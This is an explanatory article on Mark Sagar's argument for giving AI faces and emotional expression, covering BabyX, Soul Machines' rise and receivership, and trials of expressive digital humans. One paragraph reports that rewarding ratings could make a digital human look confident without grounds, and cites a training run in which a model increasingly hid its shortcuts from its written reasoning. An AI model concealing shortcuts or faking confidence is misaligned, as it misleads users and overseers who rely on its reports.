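# Mark Sagar's case for giving AI a face and emotional expression

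## Who Mark Sagar is and what he argues

Mark Sagar is a New Zealand engineer who has worked on computer models of human anatomy, especially the face, since the 1990s. He developed digital faces for films including *King Kong* and *Avatar*, then built BabyX, a virtual infant that responds to people through a camera and microphone. In 2016 he co-founded Soul Machines, a company that made on-screen characters that could show emotion while holding a conversation. Throughout his later work, he argues that people and intelligent machines will cooperate well only if the machines can display and detect the signals people use with each other, such as facial expression, gaze and emotion. He calls this humanising AI, meaning giving machines human features (a face, a voice, emotional expression) so that people can deal with them intuitively.

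### From a virtual eye to a virtual infant

Sagar came to faces through anatomy. His doctorate in engineering at the University of Auckland, from the late 1990s, combined computer graphics with mathematics and physiology to produce an anatomically correct virtual eye. It was meant for a surgical robot under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Sagar followed it there. An MIT spin-out then took him to Hollywood. According to the University of Auckland's *Dr Mark Sagar*, a profile from about 2010, one of the company's first projects was an animation of Jim Carrey's face pulling complicated expressions, and a later short film turned a young actress into a convincing 80-year-old. His aim in those days was a digital actor so realistic that no viewer would suspect it. (For characters that talk back he now takes a different line, and says they should never fool the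 user.)

The company was LifeFX, and film was only part of its business. In *An Interview with Dr. Mark Sagar*, which dates from 2022 or later, Sagar told Lee that the company was already making virtual avatars and assistants around 2000. So he came to the idea of a face as a computer interface before he worked on the blockbusters that made him known. The dot-com crash finished the company, and Sagar moved to Sony Pictures Imageworks for *Spider-Man 2* and then, in 2004, to the effects house Weta Digital in New Zealand.

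At Weta, the problem was to transfer a performance from one face to a very different one. King Kong had no lines, so the audience had to understand the gorilla from its eyes and expressions, and somebody had to work out what a human expression looks like on a gorilla. For *Avatar*, helmet cameras recorded the actors' faces while software converted the recordings in real time into the faces of blue-skinned aliens.

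Sagar won two technical Academy Awards for his work in this period. He shared the first, in 2010, with Paul Debevec, Tim Hawkins and John Monos for the Light Stage and a rendering system built around it. The Light Stage illuminates an actor's face from hundreds of angles so that a computer can later show a digital copy of the face in any lighting. Sagar won the second award alone, for facial motion retargeting. The citation, in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 83rd Scientific & Technical Awards* (2011), credits work that led to a method for turning recorded facial movement into an editable system based on expressions. An animator using such a system adjusts a smile or a frown instead of raw measurements.

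By then Sagar had come to see film as too passive a medium. He told the NZ Herald that after seven years at Weta, he wanted to combine his interests in the face, the mind, biological modelling and AI, and to build models that "could learn from experience through social interaction." He set up the Laboratory for Animate Technologies at the Auckland Bioengineering Institute, where BabyX first appeared in 2013. The University of Auckland's *Laboratory for Animate Technologies* describes BabyX as an experimental vehicle that combines simplified computer models of the neural systems involved in interaction and learning with a three-dimensional model of an infant's face and upper body.

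In an interview with *IEEE Pulse*, a magazine of the engineering society IEEE EMBS, Sagar explained why he chose to simulate an infant. The interview is undated but seems to come from before he started the company. He said that adults mask what they feel, and that a convincing simulated adult would need a lifetime of experience that nobody could supply. A baby, in his view, is the simplest human being one can simulate and still interact with. He acknowledged that the parts were "toy models", each a much reduced version of some biological system, which he put together to see how one would modulate another.

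### Digital humans and autonomous animation

A digital human, which Soul Machines also calls a "digital person", is a computer-generated face or body that converses in real time. A film character can look just as human but does not meet this definition because it cannot converse with anyone.

In film, an actor performs, cameras record the performance, and software transfers it to the character. Sagar compared this to transcribing music, because the essence of the performance has to survive on a face that may look nothing like the actor's. If there is no actor, an animator imagines what the character wants and shapes the expression to fit. Either way, a person has decided on every expression before the audience sees it, so there would be no performance to draw on if a viewer did something unexpected.

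In autonomous animation, a model inside the character generates its movements and expressions without direction from an animator or actor. Input from a camera and microphone changes the state of the model, which drives simulated facial muscles. The person in front of the screen reacts to the resulting expression, and that reaction becomes the next input. According to UCNC's *Mark Sagar*, an abstract for one of his talks, the virtual infant's model contained the facial motor system, emotional systems based on physiology, and basic neural systems for early interaction and learning. In December 2016, Sagar, Mike Seymour and the developmental psychologist Annette Henderson described this approach at greater length in *Creating Connection with Autonomous Facial Animation*.

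Kong's grief is an actor's grief, moved to another face, while an autonomous character's frown reflects the state of the model that produced it. A viewer can learn about the machine from that frown only to the extent that the same model also controls what the machine does next. In BabyX, one simulation controls both. In a commercial digital human, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and now often on images and sound) may write the words while other software moves the face. Sagar told Lee that the company's commercial characters did not have "all the complicated intelligence" of its research models, and that he expected the two to merge over time. Evidence about the research models therefore does not automatically apply to the commercial characters, or the reverse.

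### The argument in steps

Sagar has never published the argument as a formal proof. He has made it in interviews, and the wording is stable enough to reconstruct. The broad historical claim appears in an interview with Thought Economics from the Covid period (he mentions a digital person then working with the World Health Organization on Covid myths), and again, almost word for word, in Techopedia's *What This Leading Scientist Says We Should Know About Humanized AI*, from about 2023 or early 2024. The interview with Lee supplies most of the reasoning about minds. Put together, it goes like this:

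1. Cooperation is the most powerful force in human history. Sagar's examples are putting people on the moon, building microprocessors and advancing medicine.
2. Cooperation between people and intelligent machines "will define the next era of history."
3. People cooperate through face-to-face signals. Expression, gaze and tone of voice show what a partner wants, attends to and feels, and each side uses them to form a theory of mind about the other.
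4. Machines should therefore share those signals, displaying their own and detecting ours.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent is thinking, feeling or about to do. Sagar wants machines and people to be able to do this with each other. The machine should be able to tell that a customer who says "yes, this is great" with a withdrawn expression has a problem with the plan, and the customer should be able to tell what the machine is attending to and about to do.

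Sagar has two favourite illustrations of this idea. The first is a pair of jazz musicians trading phrases, each listening to the other and answering at once. He told Techopedia that he wants a rapport with technology that flows as freely. The second is a contrast between fictional machines. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, watches the crew through a lens and responds only with a voice. Sagar thinks home voice assistants have put people in the same position, because people talk to a black box and cannot see whether it is listening. C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, stands next to people and behaves enough like them that they can guess what it is thinking without an instruction manual. Sagar says the same of Data, the android in *Star Trek*.

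The argument depends less on its first two steps than their phrasing suggests. No one could settle whether cooperation is *the* most powerful force in history, but the argument requires only that cooperation matter a great deal. The second step is a forecast, and one can accept it and still think a keyboard is an adequate interface.

The third step is open to doubt, and Sagar's own examples show why. The moon landings and the microprocessor depended heavily on drawings, specifications and written procedures, which let people who had never seen each other's faces cooperate. Sagar would probably answer that writing came late. Face-to-face interaction starts from birth, as he told Techopedia, and people learn to work together that way long before they can read a specification. That is a fair point about how human cooperation begins, but experiments would be needed to show how much a practised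 adult loses by working through text.

Sagar holds that people have to communicate emotion in order to cooperate, and that a human-like face is the most intuitive place to show it. The examples of jazz musicians, C-3PO, Data and working animals all support a weaker claim, that a partner should be *legible*, meaning that one can see what it is attending to and guess what it will do. Jazz musicians coordinate largely by ear. C-3PO's face is a rigid metal mask, so people must read the robot through its voice and posture. Data has no emotions for most of *Star Trek*. In the Thought Economics interview, Sagar added people working with horses and people herding cattle with a dog, and called the shared state "flow"; neither animal has a human face. The weaker claim could be true even if the stronger one is false, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them.

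Sagar also makes two claims that can be separated from this argument. In the *IEEE Pulse* interview, he complained of AI programs "munching on lots of big data" with no grounding in social consequences, and suggested that future AI may need a human connection in the loop to keep it tied to human social values. That claim is about how a machine acquires its values, and putting a face on the screen neither proves nor disproves it. He also told Techopedia that emulating all the systems on which human intelligence is built should eventually produce general intelligence, with language models as one component that does no visual perception or emotional processing. The remark about vision is already dated, since many language models now take in images. The case for giving machines readable signals would hold even if general intelligence came by a different route.

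### Soul Machines

Soul Machines, the company that tried to sell this work, launched in late 2016 with US$7.5 million from Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm. Sagar was its first chief executive, and the entrepreneur Greg Cross joined to run the commercial side, as NZ Manufacturer's *AI deal biggest yet for University of Auckland/UniServices* reported at the time. Investors put in another US$7 million in 2018, US$40 million in early 2020 and US$70 million in early 2022. In the mid-2024 *New Zealand Herald* report *Founders out Greg Cross and Mark Sagar out, new investor in*, Keall put the total at more than US$135 million.

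Several of the company's customers did not stay. The bank ANZ introduced a digital assistant called Jamie in 2018 and withdrew it in early 2022. Air New Zealand showed an avatar named Sophie at an event in Los Angeles, then went with Oscar, a flat cartoon chatbot it developed in-house. Mercedes-Benz, which led the 2018 funding round and was supposed to be an anchor customer, was no longer on the company's list of prominent clients by 2024.

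Cross acknowledged layoffs in 2022 and 2023, and NBR's *Soul Machines laying off staff as US investment tightens* reported that the company blamed one set of cuts on a shortage of capital from American investors. By 2024 Soul Machines was selling AI assistants to the public, with plans from free to US$2,700. Several of the assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without giving a reason, both founders resigned from the board in June 2024 and Sagar stepped down as chief scientific officer at about the same time.

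Soul Machines changed direction once more. In September 2025, it was promoting Digital Workforce, a product made up of "intelligent, empathetic digital workers" for large organisations, HLTH (2025) reported. KPMG's Leon Bowker and Luke Norman became receivers on 5 February 2026 and sought buyers, according to Hunter (2026) in *Soul Machines in receivership*. The receivers' first report put the debts at more than $19.5 million, presumably New Zealand dollars, NBR reported in April in *Soul Machines owes $19.5m in receivership* (2026).

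Outside observers gave their explanations in 2024, when the company was shrinking but still trading. Mark Clare of the investment firm Clare Capital, who said he did not know Soul Machines' finances well, told Keall that AI companies with a credible product were finding it "commoditised by the bigger players." Tim Warren, founder of the chatbot firm Ambit, thought Soul Machines had started out very expensive and never landed enough large customers to justify its valuation. He said its avatars might be more realistic and emotionally responsive than the alternatives, but many buyers wanted something cheap.

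Cheap generative AI cannot be the only explanation, though. ANZ retired Jamie in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared and around the time investors put in their US$70 million. Keall quotes no reason from the bank.

The collapse is some evidence against a narrow version of Sagar's claim. At least two large companies tried a digital human, or came close, and then did without one, which suggests that for short customer enquiries the face was not worth its price to them. It is weak evidence about the wider argument, because the price, the quality of the answers and the funding climate all varied at once. Answering a question about a bank account is also very different from trading phrases with a fellow musician, and the product on sale was simpler than the research system that the theory describes. A proper test would give people the same task and the same machine, with and without the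 expressive face, and measure how well person and machine worked together.

Sagar now holds an academic position. The University of Auckland's staff list, *Auckland Bioengineering Institute*, had him as an honorary associate professor in late 2025, and his old laboratory still lists him as its primary contact. Some profiles are out of date. Noteworthy's *Mark Sagar*, updated on 23 June 2026, lists him as chief executive of Soul Machines, a title he had given up by 2023, when SIGGRAPH Asia's *Mark Sagar* listed him as chief scientific officer. His latest known public appearance is a podcast with the presenter Rachel Hunter, rova's *Creating Emotionally Intelligent AI with Mark Sagar*, released on 19 March 2025, about the future of AI and the ethics of human-machine interaction.

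## How a face carries information between person and machine

Sagar told Techopedia that interaction with a machine should be "a two-way street," with each side reading the other. The machine needs a camera and a microphone to read the user, and it needs a face only so that the user can read it.

### Reading the user

Sagar's standard example is a customer service agent. The agent asks a question, and the customer looks confused, with one eye raised and the other lowered. A human agent would immediately ask whether the customer needed more time or an explanation. With a text form, the problem becomes apparent only if the customer types a complaint or gives up.

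Software could use a camera to detect the confused look and then display an explanation in plain text, so the example supports giving machines cameras but leaves open whether they need faces. Sagar could reply that people make expressions partly for a partner's benefit and would show less to a blank screen. *Creating Connection with Autonomous Facial Animation* gives this reply some support, reporting that people at public demonstrations looked for emotional responses from BabyX and often turned from onlookers into participants. But the developers ran those demonstrations themselves and had no blank screen for comparison.

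### Reading the machine

As an example of a face carrying information from machine to person, Sagar points to Baxter, a production-line robot with a pair of eyes on a small screen. Baxter's eyes looked towards where its arm was about to move, and people got out of the way. He gives this as an anecdote, without measurements, but it would make sense. People already follow each other's gaze, so a worker needs no training, and the glance comes before the movement, which leaves time to step back.

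In this example, the warning came from the direction of Baxter's gaze, and the eyes did not need to show emotion or look real. A light projected on the floor might have given the same warning, although somebody would have had to explain what it meant. The example is therefore good support for making machines legible, but it gives little reason to make them look sad or pleased.

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa lack this channel, and Sagar told Lee that the result is an "information asymmetry" between person and device. A light on the device can solve part of this problem by showing that it is listening, but a light is less good at showing that the device has only partly understood. A puzzled look can show that mid-sentence, while the person can still rephrase.

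Sagar also wants machines to show emotion, partly because of how their users respond. He told Lee that a person may respond to a question both rationally and emotionally, and that an interaction meant to continue has to cater for both. He told Thought Economics that facial expressions also show a listener which spoken words are important and convey time-critical information at a glance.

Sagar has another reason for giving AI a face, based on how minds work. Someone who fails to reach a goal may feel sad, and the sadness then changes how that person behaves. If so, a sad face shows how the person is doing with a goal. A machine's sad face is informative in the same way only if something inside the machine does what sadness does in a person. Sagar's research models were an attempt to build such a mechanism.

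### From camera to expression

*A neurobehavioural framework for autonomous animation of virtual human faces* (Robertson, Kalarot, Sagar and colleagues, 2014) briefly describes the system. "Neurobehavioural" means that simulated neural circuits produce the character's behaviour. Sagar's 2016 article with Seymour and Henderson gives the details. The software, Brain Language, is a library of modules that researchers can connect like Lego. The simplest is a leaky integrator, a running total that rises with input and drains away when the input stops. Others are full neural networks. All of them advance in small time steps, and any variable in any module can drive any part of the animated face.

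The easiest way to follow the chain is to take one case, in which a person who has been playing with BabyX walks away.

1. **Sensing.** A webcam supplies the picture, a microphone supplies the sound, and a keyboard or touchscreen stands in for touch. Sights and sounds compete in a model of the colliculi, midbrain structures that help direct the eyes, and the winner determines where BabyX looks. Now the camera no longer picks up a face.
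2. **Neurochemicals.** The absence can set off a cascade of virtual stress hormones, depending on the level of virtual oxytocin. These chemicals are variables that can influence many circuits at once.
3. **Change of state.** An emotion in BabyX is a state of the whole system that makes particular circuits more or less sensitive. Stress lowers the threshold at which a circuit in the simulated brainstem starts the muscle pattern for crying. A disturbance too small to set off crying in a calm BabyX can therefore set it off in a stressed one.
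4. **Muscle activation.** The crying pattern passes through a model of the facial nucleus, the part of the brainstem that controls the facial muscles.
5. **Visible face.** The muscles contract and the skin moves with them. The team built a detailed face model from MRI scans, with fat, muscle and connective tissue, and simulated how the skin deforms when muscles contract singly or together. The software blends those results while BabyX runs.

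The person sees the crying face and may come back, which changes the camera's input and starts the chain again. Laughter can also pass between person and machine in this way. When Sagar offered to demonstrate BabyX's pain response at a graphics conference in 2015, the audience reacted as if he were about to hurt a baby, then laughed with relief. He laughed too, BabyX's sensors picked up his laugh, and its simulated mood improved.

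Virtual dopamine shows why the team simulated chemistry. The same variable affects BabyX's movement, learning, pupil size and blink rate, so a viewer who notices the pupils widen is seeing a side effect of a change that also influences what BabyX learns. An animator could draw wider pupils by hand, but they would not reflect any change in BabyX's internal state.

In both people and BabyX, the facial nucleus receives signals by two routes. Emotional expressions come mainly from deeper brain structures, and voluntary ones mainly from the cortex. Some stroke patients cannot smile symmetrically on request but smile normally at a joke, which suggests that the routes are separate. A newborn's cry is built in, while an expression that BabyX learns by imitating a caregiver counts as voluntary.

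In 2016, Sagar and his co-authors called the implemented models "sparse" and said validation was still to come. They planned to compare how parents responded to BabyX with how they responded to their own or another child. The article explains how a simulated state can produce an expression, but they had not yet tested whether people read that expression correctly.

### Language models as one component

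Sagar considers language models only one component of cognition because, as he told Techopedia, they work on the relations between words. A baby learns that things are hot or heavy by handling them while a caregiver supplies the words, but a language model, in his view, has the words and their associations without the physical experience.

Language models now handle much more than words. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model that can process up to three hours of video, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page currently lists systems for images, audio, video and robotics. In principle, a model processing a video call can connect a customer's raised eyebrow with the hesitation in their voice and what they have just said. Reading the user once needed specialised software, but it is becoming an ordinary function of general models.

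Sagar also thought language models lacked emotional processing, which is harder to judge because the phrase covers two abilities. One is perceiving emotion, such as recognising that a customer is confused, and video input helps with this. The other is having emotions, which in BabyX are states that persist and change how the system handles what comes next. Video input alone does not give a model such states, so a digital human could recognise its user's emotions very well and still show expressions unrelated to its own processing.

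### Whether the face makes the machine transparent

Sagar told Techopedia that a black box, where nobody knows what is going on inside, would be "kind of a dystopian future," and that a digital person should convey what it is thinking. He said its expressions should be meaningful, not "a gimmick," and should show the user what the machine is assuming and where it wants to go.

An expression can meet that standard only if the state it appears to show caused it and also affects what the machine does next. Baxter's eyes meet it if the plan that moves the arm also moves them, but lively-looking eyes that moved on a timer would not.

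BabyX's face reflects its internal state fairly well. It cries because its stress variable is high, and the same variable changes its other behaviour. Researchers can check this because the framework that Robertson and colleagues describe can display the model's live state in graphs or on a picture of the simulated brain. Most of the transparency comes from the graphs, since the face compresses thousands of changing values into one expression, and quite different states could produce the same frown. Sagar also copied the voluntary route to the facial muscles along with the emotional one, so a more developed BabyX could presumably learn to pose expressions, as people do.

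The adult characters are further from the standard. The 2016 article also introduces the Auckland Face Simulator, a system for making realistic adult avatars on the same software. A programmer can give an avatar its words as text and specify its nonverbal behaviour with simple commands or tags, so a smile may show only that somebody put a smile tag in the script. The programmer can also adjust the avatar's simulated emotional circuits. The smile would then have a cause inside the avatar, but if a separate language model had chosen the words, the customer still could not judge from the smile how reliable the answer was. The commercial characters were simpler than the research models, which damages Sagar's case here because customers met the commercial ones.

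A machine can also produce emotional signals without a matching internal state. Emma, an avatar made by Nuance Labs, made garbled sounds like screams and laughter when asked to repeat the letter "A" 100 times, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* (2026). A scream normally means that someone is in distress, but a fault in speech generation is a much more likely explanation for Emma's. A listener who relied on human instinct would have misread it.

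Training could break an established link between a digital human's expressions and its internal state. If a company rewarded a digital human for good customer ratings, it might look confident more often, whether or not it had grounds for confidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a comparable problem in text, from a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so its reasoning became a less useful guide to what it was doing.

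### A trial of expressive faces and voices

Sagar co-wrote a randomised trial that separated the effects of the face from those of the voice. For *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human*, Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021) recruited 198 adults in Auckland and analysed data from 195, about two-thirds of them university students. Each person had a 15-minute conversation with Holly, a digital human who looked like a young woman. They exchanged personal information, starting with names and working up to questions such as when the participant had last felt lonely.

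Holly had an emotional face, a neutral face or no face, in which case participants talked to a black screen. Her voice was either emotional or neutral; a voice artist had recorded every sentence both ways. That made six conditions, and the researchers randomised women and men separately. The table gives the main significant differences. The last column shows each difference divided by the pooled standard deviation, which makes outcomes on different scales comparable. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

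| Outcome | Group | Comparison | Mean scores | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holly seems caring | Everyone | Emotional voice vs neutral voice | 29.45 vs 27.42 | 0.30 higher |
| Holly seems caring | Women | Emotional voice vs neutral voice | 30.88 vs 27.14 | 0.59 higher |
| Participant feels supported | Everyone | Emotional voice vs neutral voice | 59.23 vs 65.77 | 0.34 lower |
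| Participant feels supported | Men | Emotional voice vs neutral voice | 56.29 vs 68.03 | 0.64 lower |
| Loneliness | Women | Neutral face vs no face | 13.55 vs 26.71 | 0.62 lower |
| Stress | Men | No face vs neutral face | 17.55 vs 34.36 | 0.86 lower |
| Stress | Men | No face vs emotional face | 17.55 vs 33.13 | 0.89 lower |

The emotional voice made Holly seem more caring but left people feeling less supported. Loveys and colleagues suggest that this happened because the emotions Holly expressed matched her own words and did not respond to the participant's feelings. If they are right, people can recognise a display of care and still notice that it isn't directed at them.

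The face had less effect than Sagar's argument suggests. It had no significant overall effect on closeness, felt support or perceived caring. It affected loneliness and stress, but in different directions for women and men. Women were less lonely after talking to a neutral face than to a black screen. Men reported much less stress with the black screen than with either face. They also reported less loneliness with the black screen, averaging 15.76 against 26.88 with the neutral face. However, the significant loneliness differences involving men were between men and women who had the same version of Holly, not between men who had different versions.

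Participants also rated how expressive Holly was, from 0 to 100. The emotional face scored 53 and the neutral face 40, so people noticed the difference. But the black screen, with only Holly's voice, scored 55. A neutral face apparently made Holly seem less expressive than the voice alone, and adding emotion to the face only brought the rating back to about the same level.

The evidence for a difference between women and men is limited. Each face condition had only about 31 men, the researchers tested many outcomes, and they had not predicted that men would do best with no face. Holly was the only character, and men might have responded differently to a male one. Still, the stress result is large enough that a designer should not assume a face will put everyone at ease.

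How far the trial counts against Sagar depends on which version of his idea is meant. It was a fair test of a scripted digital human with a mildly expressive face. To keep the conditions comparable, the researchers labelled each of Holly's sentences with an emotion in advance, and the label triggered her expression. They switched off her ability to mirror the participant's face, so she could not return a smile, and she showed no emotion while listening. Before speaking, she often looked towards the top right of the screen, as if thinking. People may have taken this as a sign that she was about to talk, but her next line was already scripted.

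The trial therefore left out most of the two-way exchange that Sagar thinks makes a face useful. This may have mattered, because the thesis *To Affinity and Beyond* presents evidence that interactivity itself affects how much affinity people feel for a digital human. Loveys and colleagues wanted later studies to try more pronounced facial expressions, because Holly's were deliberately subtle. They also proposed testing emotion directed at the other person, such as compassion and concern. A look of concern could show participants whether Holly had understood them if it depended on what they had just said, but a bigger smile on a scripted cue could not.

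## Learning to cooperate, teach and work together

Holly followed a script, so her next line never depended on what her partner had just done. People building something together have to respond to each other at every step. Sagar hopes to give digital characters this ability by modelling how children acquire it.

### Why start with an infant

In *Deconstructing and reconstructing turn-taking in caregiver-infant interactions*, Sagar, Henderson and colleagues (2023) start from the difficulty of building AI that cooperates naturally with a human partner. They propose modelling how cooperation develops in infants before attempting the sophisticated adult kind. Their BabyX simulates an 18-month-old, and the paper covers only its nonverbal behaviour.

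A child of that age is a convenient subject because it can already join in a game with an adult but has few words. It therefore relies little on spoken instructions to play.

The choice to model an infant also rests on a bolder idea, that adult cooperation grows out of infant cooperation and a machine built in the same order would get the foundations right. But a machine may not need to go through infancy as children do. Language models learned to follow instructions and hold long conversations from text and human feedback, without a stage like being 18 months old. The infant model is easier to defend as science, because someone studying how human cooperation begins can change one part of BabyX and see what happens to the game.

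The team chose to model turn-taking, the alternation of actions or utterances between two partners. *Your turn, my turn. Neural synchrony in mother–infant proto-conversation* gives a good reason to take even such a simple exchange seriously as cooperation. Adults in conversation leave a gap of only about 200 milliseconds between speakers. To reply that quickly, each person has to predict what the other will say and plan a response while still listening. Infants who cannot yet talk already trade sounds with their caregivers in a similar rhythm, with short gaps and little overlap. Both partners have to pay close attention to keep this up.

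### One exchange in a game

Sagar and colleagues base their model of cooperation on a model of events. An event is somebody doing something, such as a parent placing a puzzle piece. BabyX takes in events bit by bit because its simulated eyes, like real ones, attend to one thing at a time, and it has to look at an object before reaching for it. An episodic memory stores the events in order and uses the most recent ones to compute the probability of each possible next event. BabyX uses the same mechanism to choose its own actions, favouring those it predicts will turn out well.

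As a simplified illustration of how the parts could fit together, suppose a parent and BabyX are taking turns placing pieces in a touchscreen puzzle. The parent slides a piece into place. BabyX's gaze follows the movement, and it registers who acted and on what. Because they have alternated so far, its memory gives a high probability to BabyX placing the next piece and a low one to the parent placing another. Several possible actions, including reaching for a piece, looking at the parent and fussing, then compete, each suppressing the others until one wins. If reaching wins, BabyX looks at a piece, reaches for it and puts it down.

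BabyX has just made its move, and the most likely next event is a move by the parent, so BabyX waits and looks towards the parent. A design like this needs no rule telling BabyX to wait, because waiting follows from expecting someone else to act.

If the parent does nothing, the event BabyX expects doesn't happen, and BabyX becomes less confident about what comes next. The developers model confusion as low confidence combined with distress, so BabyX may start to look confused, which gives the parent a reason to move or help. A chess program also waits for its opponent, but a confused opponent can't learn anything from looking at it.

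### How the model compares with real infants

To test the model, the team studied human infants and their caregivers in detail and compared their interactions with those between BabyX and its users. They found nonverbal turn-taking in the human pairs, consistent with the model. Henderson's Early Learning Lab at the University of Auckland describes a project of this kind. Its researchers watched parents interact with children aged one and a half to two on video chat, in touchscreen games and face to face. One aim was to work with Soul Machines to build a model of early communication.

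The match is some evidence for the model, since it would have counted against the model if real infants had grabbed every piece for themselves. But the test is lenient, because a much simpler program that moved once the parent's hand had been still for a second would also take turns. To tell the two apart, a researcher could break the pattern, for instance by having the parent take two turns in a row, and check whether BabyX and real infants react alike.

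The adult may also be responsible for most of the apparent cooperation. Early in life, caregivers adapt to the infant more than the infant adapts to them. A parent who waits patiently, offers the right piece and compensates for whatever the partner doesn't do can make almost any partner look cooperative, and would presumably do the same for BabyX.

*We can work it out* discusses a stricter definition of infant cooperation, which requires both partners to share a purpose. The infant has to act in light of what the partner intends, contribute to a single joint activity and take part willingly. BabyX could make every move in the puzzle correctly by predicting who acts next, without representing that the parent wants to finish the picture. A shared goal would show when something went wrong. For example, if the parent could not find the last piece, a partner who also wanted the picture finished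 would look for it or point to it.

This definition may be too demanding, because it assumes the partners already share a plan and understand each other's purposes. Real toddlers might not always meet it, and it would be unfair to hold BabyX to a higher standard than the children it simulates. Even so, taking turns in a simple game is very different from what two adults do when they agree on a goal and divide the work.

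A 2017 profile of Sagar on the website Next Nature went much further, suggesting that robots that knew how to cooperate would be less likely to turn against people. This confuses ability with motive, since a machine could predict its partner's moves perfectly and still have different goals.

### How caregivers respond to BabyX

One clear advantage of BabyX over a real infant is that researchers can decide how it behaves. Psychologists have long been able to vary what the adult does. In the "still-face" experiment, for example, a caregiver briefly looks at a baby without reacting, which the baby finds stressful. But psychologists cannot ask a baby to stop responding to its mother.

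Henderson's team set out to do it with BabyX. The University of Auckland's *Digital infant in world-first psychology research* announced in May 2024 that the team was looking for 80 parents and other primary caregivers of children aged 12 to 36 months. The caregivers would play digital games such as puzzles with BabyX while the researchers recorded them. The team wanted to find out how specific aspects of an infant's behaviour affect the adult's response. According to the Early Learning Lab's *Examining caregivers’ interactions with a digital child*, the practical aim is to help develop ways of making parents more responsive.

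Henderson (2025) presented initial studies in *Uncovering How Infants' Communicative Signals Shape Caregivers' Responsiveness with Baby-X* at a psychology convention in Washington in May 2025. A poster at the same convention, *Modulating Joint Coordinated Engagement between Caregivers and an AI-Driven Simulation* (Bednarski, Henderson and Sagar, 2025), reported that caregivers adjusted their behaviour to the simulation's communicative cues. The poster's abstract gives no sample size or figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

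The finding supports half of the exchange Sagar has in mind, since the adults responded to BabyX's signals. But that is to be expected, because adults do most of the adapting with real infants too, and people who live with a toddler get a lot of practice. They might adjust much less to an adult character in a bank. Better evidence of cooperation would be that the pair finished the puzzle faster, or with fewer mistakes, when BabyX gave its cues than when it did not.

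### Teaching a machine and learning from one

Sagar thinks teaching can go in both directions. Next Nature reported that he had taught BabyX to identify animals and objects through face-to-face interaction. When a parent holds up a picture of a sheep and says "sheep", the word could refer to many other things in the room, so parent and learner have to attend to the same thing. People usually do this by following each other's gaze.

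When BabyX hears a happy voice and sees a smiling face, it releases virtual dopamine, which affects its learning. It also remembers events better when they are surprising or have strong emotional associations. A cross voice discourages whatever it is doing at the time. The parent can therefore steer BabyX's learning by tone of voice, much as with a child.

A language model that takes in images can now name sheep without a parent to teach it, so this method is no longer competitive for that task. Teaching through shared attention could still help with things that no training data contains, such as whose mug is whose or how a particular family likes its table laid. A learner that looked puzzled at the right moment would show the teacher which part to repeat.

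Digital humans have also taught children. In 2018, Soul Machines and the Auckland energy company Vector introduced Will, a digital teacher that talked to schoolchildren about renewable energy. Neither company appears to have published any measurement of what the children learned. BabyX's developers have considered using it to teach adults, in parenting courses and as a simulator on which medical students could practise before treating a real sick infant. McGee (2017), in *The man who built a virtual nervous system*, reported that Sagar was also looking at children's characters that would entertain and educate.

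A face might help a digital teacher by making it more appealing. If children chose to come back because they liked it, that would be a real contribution.

A face that makes a tutor more appealing could also harm learning. If the tutor does thinking that students need to practise themselves, students who use it more often miss more of that practice. A trial would have to count how often students used the tutor with and without a face, then test what they could do on their own.

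### Working with a digital colleague

Sagar told McGee in 2017 that within ten years people would be living and working with lifelike, emotionally responsive robots, though he warned that robotics lagged behind AI and that realistic robots were expensive. He gave Nadia, an on-screen assistant for Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, as an example of how people and machines might divide work. Nadia was supposed to answer the repetitive questions so that staff could deal with the complex ones.

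The ten years are nearly over. People now hand long pieces of work to AI agents, especially in software, but they mostly do it by typing. This counts against the idea that cooperation with machines *requires* a face, though a face might still improve it.

Anand van Zelderen, Sinuo Wu, Gergely Koszo and Jochen Menges studied how workers respond to humanlike agents in a virtual office. *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) describes their study, in which white-collar workers in Switzerland wore headsets and dealt with three kinds of AI agent. One replied only in text, in at most 25 words. Another was a desk robot with a voice and a humanoid shape. The most humanlike agent, Johan or Johanna, had distinctive facial features, a human physique, clothes and a name.

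People treated the humanlike agents, Johan and Johanna, much more like colleagues than they did the desk robot. They turned towards the agent when they spoke, greeted it with a hello or a wave, and said "please" and "thank you" more often. Most participants with the desk robot stared at the screen and used commands such as "explain". In interviews, many workers said they felt more comfortable with the humanlike agent. One described it as a co-worker and the desk robot as more of a tool.

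Some participants also changed how they gave instructions. One kept them short and simple for the desk robot, reasoning that machines need precision, but talked to Johanna as if to a colleague and expected her to work out what was meant. This saves effort if the agent can work it out, but otherwise its human appearance has encouraged the worker to give a worse instruction. Sagar wants machines to look human partly so that people can guess what they will do, and in this case the appearance could make the guess less accurate. The researchers found acute disappointment when an agent's speed and accuracy fell short of what its appearance suggested, though Menges thinks better AI may soon remove the mismatch.

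Participants tended to be tolerant when the humanlike agent misunderstood an instruction. Tolerance helps to keep a working relationship going, but workers who readily excuse a mistake may also check less carefully for others.

Some participants, however, found the humanlike appearance unsettling. Relying heavily on the agents, particularly the humanlike ones, could make people feel less independent, and the researchers identified a set of reactions they call "perceived worthlessness". They recommend training and guidelines that present AI as a collaborative tool under human direction and emphasise maintaining human skills.

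The study is a weak test of the face because too much else varied at once, as it did in the commercial history of Soul Machines. Johanna also had a voice, a body and a name, and the text agent's word limit may have made it seem curt regardless of its appearance. The Cambridge Judge Business School account covers feelings and manners, but includes no measure of whether people got more work done, or did it better, with Johanna than with the text agent.

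### EU limits on reading emotions

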